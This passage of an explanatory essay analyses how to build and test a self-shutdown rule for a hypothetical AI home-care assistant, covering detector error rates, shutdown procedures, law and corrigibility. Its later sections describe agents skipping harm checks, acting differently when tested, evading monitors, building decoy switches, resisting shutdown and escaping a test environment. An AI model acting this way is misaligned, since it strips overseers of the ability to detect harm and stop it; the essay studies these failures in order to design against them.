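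IEC also requires designers to state a maximum allowable spurious trip rate. Ye complains that safety engineers often ignore this requirement because false trips seem harmless. He argues that they make a plant less safe, because operators lose trust in the system and bypass it, and every restart is another chance for human error. The same could easily happen in home care, with somebody asking an engineer to turn the detector off after three false trips in a week.

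A detector can also fail silently, for instance if an update cuts off its feed of orders. Suppose this happens λ times a year on average and engineers test the detector every T years. Each fault then lasts an average of T/2 years before a test reveals it, so the detector is down about λT/2 of the time. With one fault a year, that is about 4% of the time with monthly tests and 0.14% with daily tests. A test can be as simple as sending the detector a fake wrong order and checking that the alarm goes off.

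### A higher threshold

Most detectors produce a score, and the makers choose the score at which an alarm goes off. Raising it reduces false alarms but lets more harm through. To see how much, assume that the scores of harmless and harmful exchanges follow two bell curves of equal width, placed so that one threshold gives the 1% and 95% of the example. Moving the threshold then gives:

| False-alarm rate | Harmful exchanges caught per day | False alarms per day | Alarms that are right |
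|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 81 | 1,000 | 7% |
| 0.01% | 60 | 100 | 38% |
| 2.7 in a billion | 3 | 0.003 (one a year) | over 99% |

At the threshold that gives one false trip a year, nearly every alarm is correct, but the detector misses 97 of the 100 harmful exchanges. Real scores won't follow bell curves exactly, especially at the extremes, so the last row is only a rough guide.

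OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* reports that when harmful content got past the company's safeguards, it was usually because a classifier had underestimated the content's severity. The company was adjusting its thresholds so that the protections would trigger when they should, which would presumably also cause more false alarms.

### Two detectors out of three

Plants often install three sensors and act only when at least two agree. If the makers used three detectors like the one in the example, and the detectors' errors were independent, the vote would go wrong only when at least two were wrong about the same exchange:

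- Missed: 3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ ≈ 0.7% of harmful exchanges, or fewer than one a day instead of 5.
- Falsely flagged: 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.03% of harmless exchanges, or about 298 a day instead of 9,999.

Both kinds of error fall, which no change of threshold can achieve. About a quarter of the alarms would now be right.

The total of 298 false alarms a day holds only if the detectors' errors are independent. Suppose instead that each detector shares 10% of its errors with both of the others. These shared errors alone cause 0.1 × 1% × 999,900, or about 1,000, false alarms a day, and raise the total to about 1,240. Adding more detectors with the same weakness would not bring the total below 1,000.

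Ye's formula for the spurious trip rate of a two-out-of-three system has the same structure:

spurious trip rate = 6(1 − β)²λ²D + βλ

Here λ is the rate of false trips from one sensor, β is the share of those trips that affect all the sensors at once, and D is the average time until someone clears a fault. Independent faults rarely coincide, so the first term is usually negligible and βλ is a good approximation, as Ye notes. *SIL Calculations and use of IEC 61508 6* (2024) gives the equivalent formula for failure on demand, which also has a term for shared failures that voting can't remove.

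For AI detectors, β could be far above 10%. Axios reports a test in which Anthropic ran its monitor ten times on each of 40 simulated attacks. The monitor caught 8 attacks every time and never caught 20 of them. It must have caught the other 12 between one and nine times each, so its average catch rate per run was between 23% and 47%. If the runs had failed independently, even a 23% catch rate would have left only about 3 of the 40 attacks undetected after ten runs. Because 20 went undetected, the monitor probably could not detect certain kinds of attack, and running it again would have helped little. Three detectors from different developers should have fewer failures in common than repeated runs of one monitor, but they may have been trained on much of the same text.

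Detectors may also rely on the same records. In the earlier example, the assistant ordered 10 mg because it had an outdated prescription, and three detectors that checked the order against that prescription would all approve it. The IEC asks engineers to look for this kind of overlap between a plant's control system and its protection system, and recommends independence, diversity and physical separation. For the assistant, at least one detector should therefore get its prescriptions directly from the doctor's system.

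### A graded response

The makers can also make most alarms less disruptive. An alarm about one order could hold that order until a pharmacist looks at it. Several alarms about one patient could transfer her to a nurse, and a run of wrong orders could suspend ordering for everyone while reminders continue. Only the worst cases would shut down the whole service.

If a nurse needs two minutes per alarm, checking the single detector's 10,094 daily alarms would take 336 hours, or 42 nurses on eight-hour shifts. Two-out-of-three voting would cut that to about two nurses, or six if the detectors share 10% of their errors. With the single detector, about 210 alarms would arrive every half hour, which would make OpenAI's 30-minute limit for checking severe alerts unworkable.

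Reviewers make mistakes too. With a single detector, a nurse would see about 105 false alarms for each real one, which makes it hard to stay alert. Experts also disagree about difficult cases. OpenAI found that mental health clinicians agreed with one another 71–77% of the time when judging whether ChatGPT's responses in such conversations were desirable.

When deciding on a full shutdown, the number of alarms is more informative than any single alarm. The detector in the example raises about 421 alarms an hour, and if they are independent and evenly spread, chance typically moves that figure by about 20 either way. If the rule were to shut the system down at 525 alarms in an hour, chance alone would then trigger it less than once a century. If a faulty update sent 1,000 wrong orders in an hour, the rule would trigger after roughly 110 of them. In practice, alarms will cluster around breakfast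 and in flu season, so the makers would have to compare each hour with similar hours and leave a wider margin.

The hourly count would miss a fault that spread the same 1,000 wrong orders over a day, since that adds only about 40 alarms an hour. A daily count would show it clearly. But neither count would reveal a single catastrophic mistake, and under the makers' specification a grave harm to one person is enough for a shutdown. The shutdown rule for that case has to depend on a confirmed event, such as a pharmacist's finding that a wrong order put someone in hospital.

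### Slow harm

These methods all detect separate events, so they would miss a patient who grows a little lonelier every month. Studies of chatbot users show how hard that kind of harm is to detect.

In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues from MIT and OpenAI asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to one of nine groups, which combined text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice with personal, impersonal or freely chosen topics. People who used the chatbot for longer each day were lonelier, socialised less and were more emotionally dependent on it at the end of the study, even after accounting for where they started on these measures.

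Fang and colleagues did not assign how long people talked, so this result may not show harm. Lonely people may talk for longer. On average, loneliness and socialising both fell slightly over the four weeks. Every group used a chatbot, so the season could explain both changes. The home-care makers could easily log each patient's minutes of use, but a rule that shut the system down after heavy use might cut off the people with the fewest others to talk to.

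Surveys have the same weakness. HealthDay's *One-Third Of Young Adults Have Used AI Chatbots For Mental Health Help* (2026) reports on 1,500 Americans aged 18 to 24. Those who had used a chatbot for mental health help in the previous month were 2.2 times as likely as the others to report clinically significant depressive symptoms. They were also more likely to have asked friends and family for advice, which suggests that distress drove them to seek help wherever they could find it. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) reports lower wellbeing among users who wanted companionship from Character.AI, a service for chatting with invented personas. But people with few friends were also more likely to use it for companionship. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) links sustained use to lower wellbeing through reduced contact with other people, as in the case of the father whose daughter stopped ringing.

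A randomised trial with a group that doesn't use a chatbot is better evidence. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) assigned people either to chat with the companion chatbot Replika or to play word games for three weeks. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) appears to report the same trial's results, with 183 participants. The chatbot had no overall effect on loneliness or human relationships, and four weeks later the word games had proved more habit-forming. This is mildly reassuring, but a trial with about 90 people in each group has an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if the effect is at least 0.4 standard deviations, which is fairly large, and a slow harm could be much smaller.

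*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger experiment, which adjusted a language model's internal activity to make it friendlier or more distant. In the experiment, 2,028 UK adults talked to one version every weekday for four weeks, and another 1,506 talked to one version once. At first, people rated the friendly versions 11 points out of 100 more engaging than the distant ones, but by the twentieth session the gap was 4 points. Meanwhile, sadness at the end of conversations increased, and it increased faster with the friendlier versions. Four weeks of use had no discernible benefit for psychosocial health.

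A patient's enjoyment of the assistant is therefore a poor guide to her attachment to it, and neither shows whether it is good for her. Approval can even be misleading, since Sharma and colleagues found that users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion. Relatives may not notice a problem either. RAND's *Nearly 1 in 5 U.S. Adolescents and Young Adults Use AI Chatbots* (2026) reports a survey of 1,009 people aged 12 to 21, in which 63% of those who had asked a chatbot for mental health advice had told nobody.

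The most promising way to detect slow harm is to compare patients who have the assistant with patients who don't. Suppose the assistant lowers life satisfaction by 0.1 points on average, and patients' scores have a standard deviation of 2 points (both figures are invented). That effect is too small to detect in a single patient. To have an 80% chance of detecting it, the makers would need to randomly assign about 6,300 patients to each group. This is feasible with 200,000 patients, for example by introducing the assistant to new areas at randomly chosen times. But the comparison would take months, so it suits a regular review by people better than an automatic shutdown.

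### Testing the detector

Before relying on a detector, the makers need to know how often it misses harm. They can estimate this by planting harmful exchanges and counting the misses. If the detector catches all n planted exchanges, the makers can be 95% confident that its miss rate is below about 3/n. To show with the same confidence that it misses fewer than one in 1,000, they need about 3,000 planted exchanges if it misses none, or about 4,700 if it misses one.

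The false-alarm rate takes far longer to establish. To show with the same confidence that false alarms will occur no more than once a year, the makers would need about 1.1 billion harmless exchanges without one, or three years of service.

The trials have to be independent, and 3,000 versions of the same wrong dose are closer to one trial than to 3,000. They also have to resemble real use. OpenAI's automated tests rated 92% of a new model's responses as compliant in more than 1,000 mental health conversations, but OpenAI had deliberately chosen difficult ones and warns that the error rates don't represent ordinary traffic. If the home-care makers chose easy cases, their results would be misleadingly good.

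The 3/n rule fails altogether if the assistant behaves differently when tested. Suppose the testers invent 3,000 patients with complete, tidy records. With these patients the assistant explains each order in full, and the detector uses the explanations to catch every planted error. Real records are messier, and for 10% of real errors the assistant gives no explanation and the detector misses them. The rule would put the miss rate below 0.1% when it is really at least 10%. Testing another 3,000 invented patients would lower the estimate to 0.05% without changing the real miss rate.

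The assistant needn't intend any of this, since training alone can make a model respond differently to tidy records. A system with something to gain from misleading its detector would be even harder to test. The makers can reduce the problem by planting wrong orders among real ones, with a pharmacist ready to intercept the planted orders, and by checking whether the detector's alarm rate is the same in tests as in real use.

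Developers can also pay outsiders to try to beat the detector. Axios reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's monitoring and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities, some of which Anthropic has since fixed. Such attacks reveal weaknesses that random trials would probably miss. But they can't show how often the detector will miss harm, because an attacker's attempts aren't a random sample of the mistakes the assistant will make.

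## What the system does when it shuts down

The makers' specification requires the home-care assistant to shut down if it causes one hospital admission, but the shutdown itself could cause more. Suppose the detector finds that the assistant is sending wrong orders, and the rule shuts it down when another 40,000 patients are due a reminder in the next hour. If one in ten of them misses a dose without the reminder, and one missed dose in 2,000 leads to a hospital admission (all invented figures), the shutdown causes two admissions.

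The shutdown therefore meets its own trip condition, and the only remedy in the rule is the shutdown that caused the harm. The line about causation doesn't help, because it compares what happened with a world in which the assistant followed the prescription, the care plan and the rule. That world is impossible, since the rule forbids the reminder that the care plan requires at eight o'clock.

The makers could add an exception so that harm from a shutdown never counts. The exception is easy to apply during a fault because it needs no estimates. But it treats a sudden power cut at eight the same as an orderly stop at ten with nurses ready to take over, and the harm from mistaken shutdowns would never count against the rule.

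The rule could instead require the assistant to stop only if stopping averts more harm than it causes, as in the threshold formula. Missed doses would then count, but they would have to be estimated quickly, perhaps from the same faulty records that caused the problem. This comparison also makes a system harder to stop as people come to depend on it more. As daughters give up their evening calls, a shutdown does more harm, so the rule lets the assistant do more harm before it has to stop.

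The best option is probably to make the comparison in advance. The makers design a shutdown procedure, estimate the harm it would still cause, and set the threshold accordingly. They can then add a limited exception:

> The assistant must shut down by the agreed procedure. Harm that the procedure could not prevent is not a reason to keep running.

A careless shutdown still breaks this rule. The assistant doesn't have to weigh admissions against wrong orders at eight in the evening, but how well the exception works depends on the procedure.

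### Escalators, chemical plants and railways

*The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) traces how law and engineering have dealt with stopping older machines, starting with the escalator. Anyone may press the red button, and stopping is generally safe, although an abrupt halt can injure riders. The usual difficulty is getting someone to press it, which an automatic rule doesn't require. In February 2026 a man fell at the bottom of an escalator near Boston and his shirt tightened around his throat. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes before a transit employee stopped the machine, and he died ten days later.

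Shutting down a chemical plant abruptly may release the toxic gas that the operators wanted to contain, because the running process keeps heat, pressure and reactive material in check. Engineers therefore plan the order of the shutdown in advance. Stopping some of the assistant's work abruptly can also cause harm. For example, a patient who is gradually reducing her steroid dose with its help still needs the next step of the schedule, because stopping the tablets suddenly can be dangerous.

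Stopping one train affects the trains behind it. When a passenger on a modern train pulls the alarm between stations, the train keeps moving, and the driver decides whether to stop there or continue to a platform where people can get off safely. This can go wrong if nobody tells the passengers what is happening. At Holland Park station in London in 2013, passengers pulled the alarm when a carriage filled with smoke. The alarm worked as designed, but they saw no response, and about thirteen of them, including children, climbed out onto the track.

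The home-care assistant also has relatives, carers and pharmacists around it. If it shuts down without explanation, a patient may assume that no dose is due, or take two to be safe.

Perez treats AI agents as a fourth kind of case because they combine these difficulties and may also work against their own stop.

### Which parts stop, and in what order

Perez mentions that machinery standards distinguish between cutting the power immediately and bringing the machine to a controlled stop first. The assistant needs both options because people miss some of its functions sooner than others.

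If each patient gets one refill a month, about 6,700 refills fall due every day. Most patients will have a few tablets left, so ordering can stop at once with little immediate harm. Stopping reminders, however, may cause patients to miss doses within the hour. When the fault is in the orders, the assistant should first lose its permission to place them, then end its conversations, and stop sending reminders only when something else has taken them over. If the fault produces 1,000 wrong orders an hour, a fifteen-minute shutdown that left ordering until last would let another 250 through.

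The shutdown order changes if the fault is in the reminders. An assistant that is wrongly telling people to take a second dose has to stop sending reminders within seconds, even if no replacement is ready. The makers therefore need more than one shutdown sequence, and the detector has to identify which function is faulty as well as detect the fault. If it can't identify the function, the whole system should stop at once.

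Stopping the service for one patient lets the other 199,999 keep using it. This makes sense when the cause is specific to that patient, such as a mix-up between two people with the same name. It is a poor response to a faulty update, which will produce the same error for other patients.

Partial shutdowns also become more harmful over time. If only ordering stops, the assistant will keep reminding patients to take tablets that nobody has reordered. After a week, about 47,000 patients will have missed a refill. A partial shutdown therefore needs a deadline by which pharmacists take over the stopped work, and the makers need to check beforehand that the pharmacists can do it.

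### Tasks, copies and helpers

Turning off the model that writes the assistant's messages doesn't stop everything the assistant has started. Perez lists six places where someone can halt a running agent. The home-care examples below are additions:

| Where the stop acts | Who usually controls it | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The model's output | Model provider | An order already issued still goes through |
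| Connections to tools and services | Home-care company | The program retries, or finds another route to the pharmacy |
| The server that runs the assistant's program | Home-care company or cloud operator | The program can start again elsewhere |
| The servers that run the model | Model provider | The program keeps running, with requests already sent |
| The processors | Chip maker or regulator | No law in Perez's survey provides for a stop here |
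| The electricity supply | Utility or data centre | Logs may be lost, and orders already sent are unaffected |

An assistant may also have started helper agents. Suppose it sent one to find a scarce medicine, and that helper has already reserved stock at four pharmacies for one patient. If only the assistant stops, the helper may go on to reserve more at a fifth. The makers should therefore keep a list of every helper and copy, and give each one a permission that expires after five minutes unless a separate program renews it. An 1898 railway rule book used the same principle when it required a driver who had run over a warning detonator to treat the absence of any further signal as a danger signal.

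For reminders, though, silence should start a basic alarm on the patient's own phone. If silence only stopped the reminders, a brief network fault would leave patients without them.

The list of helpers may be incomplete. When OpenAI's agents broke out of their test environment in July 2026, they communicated through a shared store of software that they were supposed to read but not modify. Perez acknowledges that this channel was another place to intervene and that the list of six omits it.

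Shutting the assistant down doesn't reverse what it has already done. If it sent out 110 wrong orders before the rule triggered, some of the tablets may still be in delivery vans while others have reached patients' homes. Someone has to cancel the deliveries in transit and phone the patients who have already received their tablets. The assistant can't do this because it is off, and nobody should trust it with the job even if it were on.

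### A safe state for home care

A stopped system can still be dangerous. In July 2013 a railway engineer parked a train carrying 7.7 million litres of crude oil on a slope above the Canadian town of Lac-Mégantic. He applied too few hand brakes, so the train also depended on air brakes, which needed a running locomotive. When that locomotive caught fire, firefighters shut off its fuel and electrical breakers, following the railway's instructions. The air pressure leaked away, the train rolled into the town, and the fire and explosions killed 47 people. As Perez recounts, regulators responded with rules for securing stopped trains.

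The equivalent mistake in home care would be a backup that needs the assistant. An alarm program that asks the assistant for each patient's schedule would fail along with it. For the invented service, the makers could define the safe state like this:

- The assistant, its copies and its helpers can't send messages or place orders.
- A pharmacist has confirmed or cancelled every order that has not yet reached a patient.
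- Every patient has another source of reminders that works without the assistant and takes its doses from the doctor's records.
- A named person is responsible for each patient who can't manage with an alarm.
- Patients, relatives and carers know that the assistant has stopped and whom to ring.
- The logs are intact.

People can't take over all of the assistant's work. If a call takes five minutes, ringing the 40,000 patients due a reminder between eight and nine would take about 3,300 hours. But suppose an alarm is enough for all but the 400 who take time-critical medicines such as insulin and need help with them. Ringing those 400 would take 33 hours, so 17 nurses could do it in two hours.

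A good handover also allows a stricter rule. If the alarms and calls prevented nine in ten of the missed doses, the expected admissions from an evening shutdown would fall from 2 to 0.2. The threshold is proportional to the harm done by stopping, so if missed doses account for that harm, the threshold could fall to a tenth of its previous level. Improving the handover is a better way to limit the harm from shutdowns than raising the threshold.

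The handover is itself risky because it gives people access to records and control. Perez cites a case in which an agent shut itself down, deleted its files and transferred its administrative privileges to a stranger who had only changed his display name to match the owner's. Someone impersonating the duty nurse could get hold of 200,000 medical records in the same way, so the procedure has to check who is taking over.

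### When people miss the system

A patient may also miss the assistant itself. In February 2023 the makers of the companion chatbot Replika removed its erotic role-play, and many users felt that their companion had become someone else. In *Lessons from an App Update at Replika AI*, Julian De Freitas and colleagues found that users who felt this way tended to mourn more, and that users valued the new version less than the original. Users reacted similarly in August 2025, when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT. Some described losing a friend, and within days the company restored the old model for paying customers.

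These episodes show that withdrawal can distress people, but not how often it does or how long the distress lasts. The people who post about a loss are likely to be the ones who feel it most, and Replika changed rather than stopped. Still, a housebound patient who talks to the assistant every day could be at least as attached to it, and a phone alarm will not replace those conversations. The makers can tell patients from the start that the assistant may stop without warning, and the shutdown procedure can include a message asking relatives to ring that evening. For the father whose daughter no longer calls, this could both ease the loss of the assistant and put him back in touch with her.

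Ending one conversation can also hurt someone. In August 2025 Anthropic gave two of its Claude models the ability to end a conversation in its chat app, partly out of concern for the models' possible welfare. The feature is a last resort for when a user persists with abusive or harmful requests, and the user can start a new conversation immediately. Anthropic instructed Claude not to use it when someone might be at imminent risk of harming themselves or others.

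The PAUSE Act, a Californian bill, took nearly the opposite approach. According to Perez, the bill, which did not become law, would have required operators of companion chatbots to stop replies to a user who expressed a crisis twice within 72 hours until a human moderator had reviewed the case. Stopping the replies is safer than Anthropic's exception if the chatbot is more dangerous than silence. That depends on how the chatbot is behaving and how soon a person can respond, since a moderator who replies the next morning is too late. If a nurse can join within a minute, the home-care assistant should stay on the line until she does, unless its own messages are making things worse.

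### How AI systems have been stopped

To find out what stops harmful AI systems in practice, Perez examined 1,400 incidents from the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms. Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, classified every incident without seeing each other's answers. Perez resolved their disagreements by a procedure fixed in advance and personally decided the cases involving agents or physical harm. Perez excluded 187 incidents in which AI was only incidental to the harm, leaving 1,213.

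In 972 of these, or about 80%, nothing stopped the system. The other 241 divide as follows:

| What stopped the system | Incidents |
|---|---|
| A private organisation's decision, such as withdrawing a product | 76 |
| An order from a government agency | 58 |
| A court order | 41 |
| A cutoff by a platform or cloud provider | 34 |
| A technical cutoff inside the system | 32 |

A self-termination rule belongs in the last row, which accounts for under 3% of all the incidents.

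In 340 of the 972 cases, someone could have stopped the system but didn't. In the other 632, a stop was possible in principle, but Perez judged that legal or institutional authority was missing in 506 cases and technology in 126. But for agents that act over several steps with little supervision, the technology was missing in 30 of 35 cases. The home-care assistant is more like these agents than like the deepfakes and biased scoring systems that make up much of the database.

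The 80% figure comes from a database of reported failures, which is less likely to include a stop that quietly prevents harm, so it is not an estimate for AI systems in general. Perez also didn't count withdrawals that came after the harm was complete. In the retained incidents, the models agreed on what had stopped the system roughly 80% of the time, but on whether a stop was feasible only 60% of the time. Perez rechecked 24 cases on which the models had agreed, chosen mostly because they were difficult or serious, and changed five. The legal share depends heavily on classifying deepfakes and similar content as a legal problem. The biggest gap for the home-care makers is that none of these figures measures how much harm the 241 stops caused.

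### What the law requires

Perez also surveyed forty laws, standards and company policies on AI, and found binding requirements about stopping in only seven. These seven come from the European Union, California, China, Korea and Vietnam. Only three provide a way to stop a system in operation, while the others mostly suspend a service or its use. None fully specifies how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve or when the system may resume. The survey doesn't cover every jurisdiction and leaves out sector-specific laws, so other duties may well apply to a medical service.

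Article 14(4)(e) of the EU AI Act comes closest to the makers' problem. It requires that human overseers be able to interrupt a high-risk system with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it "to a halt in a safe state". The Act does not define a safe state or specify who may order the halt, and no public authority may press the button. Because the article is about human overseers, a self-termination rule alone could not satisfy it, but the rule and the button could use the same shutdown procedure.

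The Act is in force, but this duty does not apply yet. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) that an amendment had postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system. Whether the home-care assistant would be high-risk may depend on whether it counts as a medical device.

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill before the U.S. Congress, is more specific about what happens to users. The Department of Homeland Security would have to consider requiring companies to be able to slow a system down, disable one capability, or move dependent services to a backup or an earlier version, and whether such measures could disrupt critical infrastructure. A company that received an emergency order would have to preserve its model and operating data and tell users how the order might affect them. It could ask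 for reconsideration within 48 hours, but the order would remain in effect in the meantime. The bill sets no conditions for a restart. Its sponsors introduced it on 23 July 2026, and it has not become law.

The bill covers systems developed with more than $100 million worth of computing power, and only if the company earns at least $500 million a year from them. The home-care company would need $2,500 a year from each patient to reach that figure, so it would probably be exempt. The supplier of its underlying model might not be, and an order against the supplier could stop the assistant from working even if the assistant was not at fault.

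Something similar happened in June 2026, when the US government barred foreign nationals from using two of Anthropic's models. The company could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. Fable 5, the publicly available one, did not return worldwide until 1 July, almost three weeks later. In an opinion piece, Lieu complained that the government had no options between doing nothing and a global shutdown. A home-care service built on Fable 5 would have needed a safe state that worked when someone else turned off the model and that could last for weeks.

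### Who may restart it

Shutting a program down may achieve little if other software restarts it. Many servers automatically replace a program that has stopped, because they treat the stop as a crash. The shutdown mechanism should therefore revoke the assistant's permission to run, and only people should be able to restore that permission.

Because the company has a financial interest in a quick restart, the panel that sets the values for harm should decide whether to restart the system, and an independent pharmacist should check the evidence. The panel should also take delay into account, because patients are managing with alarms and phone calls in the meantime.

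Perez gives two examples of restarts that depended on evidence. The US aviation regulator grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019, days after its second fatal crash. It set no return date, and lifted the ban in November 2020 after specifying the corrections each aircraft needed before flying again. Fable 5 came back after Anthropic had trained a classifier to block the safeguard bypass that had prompted the government's order. That repair was much narrower, and testing it would show little about other ways around the safeguards.

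For the home-care assistant, the panel could ask for an explanation of the fault, a repair, a replay of the exchanges that tripped the rule, and a trial with some of the patients. A trial with 20,000 patients would involve about 670 refills a day. If the assistant placed no wrong orders in four and a half days, the makers would have roughly 3,000 correct ones and could be 95% confident that its error rate was below one in 1,000. A trial with 2,000 patients would put fewer people at risk but take 45 days. In either case, a pharmacist should check every order before it goes out, so that the trial doesn't depend on the detector under review.

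The company will also be under pressure to loosen the rule, particularly if the last shutdown was unnecessary. Suppose the rule shuts the assistant down at 525 alarms in an hour, against a normal level of 421, and the company raises the limit by 20% at every restart. After six restarts the limit is 1,568. A faulty update that sends 1,000 wrong orders an hour would produce about 1,370 alarms, so it would no longer trigger a shutdown. None of the six increases would have looked reckless, and each would have got the reminders running again sooner.

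Sometimes the limit that triggered a shutdown is too low, but the decision to change the rule should be separate from the decision to restart. The assistant should restart under the old rule or a stricter one, and the panel can consider a looser rule later, when nobody is waiting for the service. Any new rule should be one that would have shut the assistant down in every earlier case of real harm. Without these safeguards, the company can cancel each shutdown by redefining the danger that caused it. Conitzer's proposal for AI systems that aim to be shut down has a similar weakness, because it assumes that developers will stop building stronger AI after such a shutdown.

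## Where the rule sits in the system and what incentives it creates

The company that runs the home-care assistant has a financial reason to loosen the rule after a shutdown. If the assistant is an agent that pursues goals, it may have a reason to get round the rule before any shutdown happens. How strong that reason is depends largely on where the makers put the rule. They have four main options:

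- A penalty in the system's goals lowers the agent's score for doing harm or for interfering with the rule.
- A hard constraint forbids certain actions, however much the agent would gain by them.
- Utility indifference adjusts the goals so that the agent expects equal value whether or not the rule trips.
- A separate mechanism outside the agent runs the detector and carries out the shutdown.

Designers can also make shutdown the system's goal, which creates its own incentives. In all of these cases, saying that an agent "wants" or "prefers" something means only that it would pick that option.

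### The incentive not to know

Suppose an agent values each day of running at 1 and can run for 100 days. On the first morning it can check whether it is harming anyone. There is a 20% chance that the check finds harm, in which case the rule shuts the agent down at once and it gets nothing. Avoiding the check costs it 1, perhaps because it has to spend a day's work rearranging its records. (These figures are invented.) The expected values are:

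- Checking: 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 0 = 80
- Not checking: 100 − 1 = 99

An expected-utility maximiser therefore doesn't check whether it is harming its patients. The rule triggers only when harm is found, so if nobody checks, the system never gets an order to shut down and never disobeys one. But its patients are as badly off as if it had disabled the shutdown mechanism.

Free information normally can't make a decision-maker expect to do worse, because they can ignore it if it's unhelpful. But here the agent can't ignore a bad result, because it triggers the rule.

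The agent's incentive to avoid the check also grows as harm to its patients becomes more likely. If p is the chance that the check finds harm, checking is worth 100(1 − p), so the agent gains 100p − 1 by avoiding it. This gain is 19 in the example and 89 if harm is 90% likely.

Training can lead a system to behave as if it had done this calculation, even if it never did. If the makers train the assistant to complete as many exchanges as possible, and versions that check carefully shut down more often, training will tend to favour versions that check less carefully.

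### A penalty in the system's goals

The makers could penalize the agent for skipping the check. In the example, any penalty above 19 would be enough. But the penalty has to exceed 100p − 1, and the makers want the check because they don't know p. If the agent could run for 1,000 days, the penalty would have to exceed 199. The makers could choose a very large penalty to be safe, but that would give the agent a strong reason to comply only in form, for instance by running the check on last month's records.

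In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) object to penalties. If an agent gains by deceiving its programmers, they argue, a penalty for deception gives it a reason to search for ways of misleading them that don't meet the definition of deception. They consider it a mistake to build a system that runs this search, even if the search is likely to fail. They compare this to a toaster that burns the bread, which nobody should fix by adding a refrigerating element to counteract the heating coil.

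Training an aversion into the agent has similar problems. Suppose engineers give an agent less reward whenever it blocks access to its off switch, until it stops doing so. Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, points out that the agent may have learned to avoid only the particular tricks that cost it reward, rather than interfering with the switch in general. It might still build a decoy switch or talk people out of pressing the real one. The aversion could also be strong enough during training but too weak when the agent later finds a chance to achieve far more than it ever did before. Thornley argues that nobody understands AI systems well enough to rule out either problem.

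A better version penalises the harm itself. If undetected harm counts as a loss of H in the agent's goals, not checking is worth 99 − 0.2H. An agent that gives its patients enough weight, with H above 95, therefore prefers to check whether it is hurting them.

This works only if the goals contain the right account of harm. Soares and colleagues imagine a system that maximises people's internal satisfaction. Its programmers expect to correct it by telling it that they are dissatisfied. The system would try to learn whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more, and would still resist being turned off while it was drugging them. A home-care assistant with the goal of maximising pleasure could apply the same reasoning when it orders medication refills.

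Even an agent with the right account of harm might overrule its detector. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) develops the "off-switch game" of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, in which a robot can act at once or let a person decide whether to switch it off. A robot that is unsure what the person wants has a reason to let her decide. That reason weakens if the robot is certain of her wishes and expects her to make mistakes.

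The same reasoning applies to a detector. Only 0.94% of the home-care detector's alarms were right. An agent that knew this could conclude at each alarm that its patients were better off if it stayed on. It would be correct more than 99% of the time, but the rule exists for the cases where it would be wrong.

### Corrigibility and utility indifference

Soares and colleagues wanted an agent that has no incentive to resist correction in the first place. They call an agent corrigible if it does at least four things:

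- It tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off.
- It does not manipulate or deceive them.
- It tends to repair safety measures that break, or at least reports the fault.
- It preserves their ability to correct it or shut it down, even as it modifies itself or creates new systems.

Repair matters a great deal for a self-termination rule, because a rule with a broken detector never trips.

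"Corrigibility" (Soares et al., 2015) simplifies the problem to an agent with a shutdown button. The programmers have written a goal for normal operation, U_N, which may be flawed, and a goal that rewards shutting down, U_S. The agent acts, sees whether anyone has pressed the button, and then acts again. A good design would make the agent shut down after a press, without giving it an incentive to prevent or cause the press. The agent should also build only successors that obey shutdown commands, and should pursue U_N as long as nobody presses the button.

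Soares and colleagues prove that the obvious design, in which the agent follows U_N unless someone presses the button and U_S if someone does, fails when the two goals offer different amounts of value. If shutting down is worth too little, the agent will work to prevent the press. If it is worth too much, the agent will try to get the button pressed, and may even do harm so that the programmers press it. That danger is greater with a rule about wellbeing, because harming a patient triggers the rule.

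Utility indifference, a technique from Stuart Armstrong, equalises the two values automatically. In Soares and colleagues' version, the agent's utility is:

- U_N if nobody presses the button
- U_S + f(a₁) if somebody does

The adjustment term is

f(a₁) = E[U_N | no press; a₁] − E[U_S | press; a₁]

where E is the expected value given what follows the bar. The term credits the agent with whatever it would have expected to achieve without the press, and subtracts what it expects to get from shutting down.

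In the 100-day example, an agent that checks and finds nothing can expect 100, so a trip now also gives it 100. Checking is worth 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 100 = 100. Not checking is still worth 99, so the agent checks. The credit is only a number in the agent's utility function, so the makers give up nothing to provide it.

Soares and colleagues prove that such an agent shuts down after someone presses the button and, until then, behaves exactly like an agent that pursues U_N and is certain that nobody will press it. That certainty removes the motive to resist, but they note that it also has bad effects.

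One problem is that the agent won't make any sacrifice to keep its shutdown working. In their example, it writes software for heavy machinery on a building site, and won't put any effort into making the machines halt when someone presses the button. The home-care agent would neglect its detector too. Suppose the detector breaks and repairing it would take a hundredth of a day's work. The agent expects 99.99 if it repairs the detector and 100 if it doesn't, so it leaves the detector broken.

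The agent in the 100-day example checks only because it would lose a day's work by avoiding the check. In practice, being careful usually takes more effort. If checking lost the agent 2 days of work and skipping the check lost it none, checking would be worth 98 and skipping 100. Indifference removes the agent's reason to avoid a bad result but not its reason to save effort, so it would skip the check.

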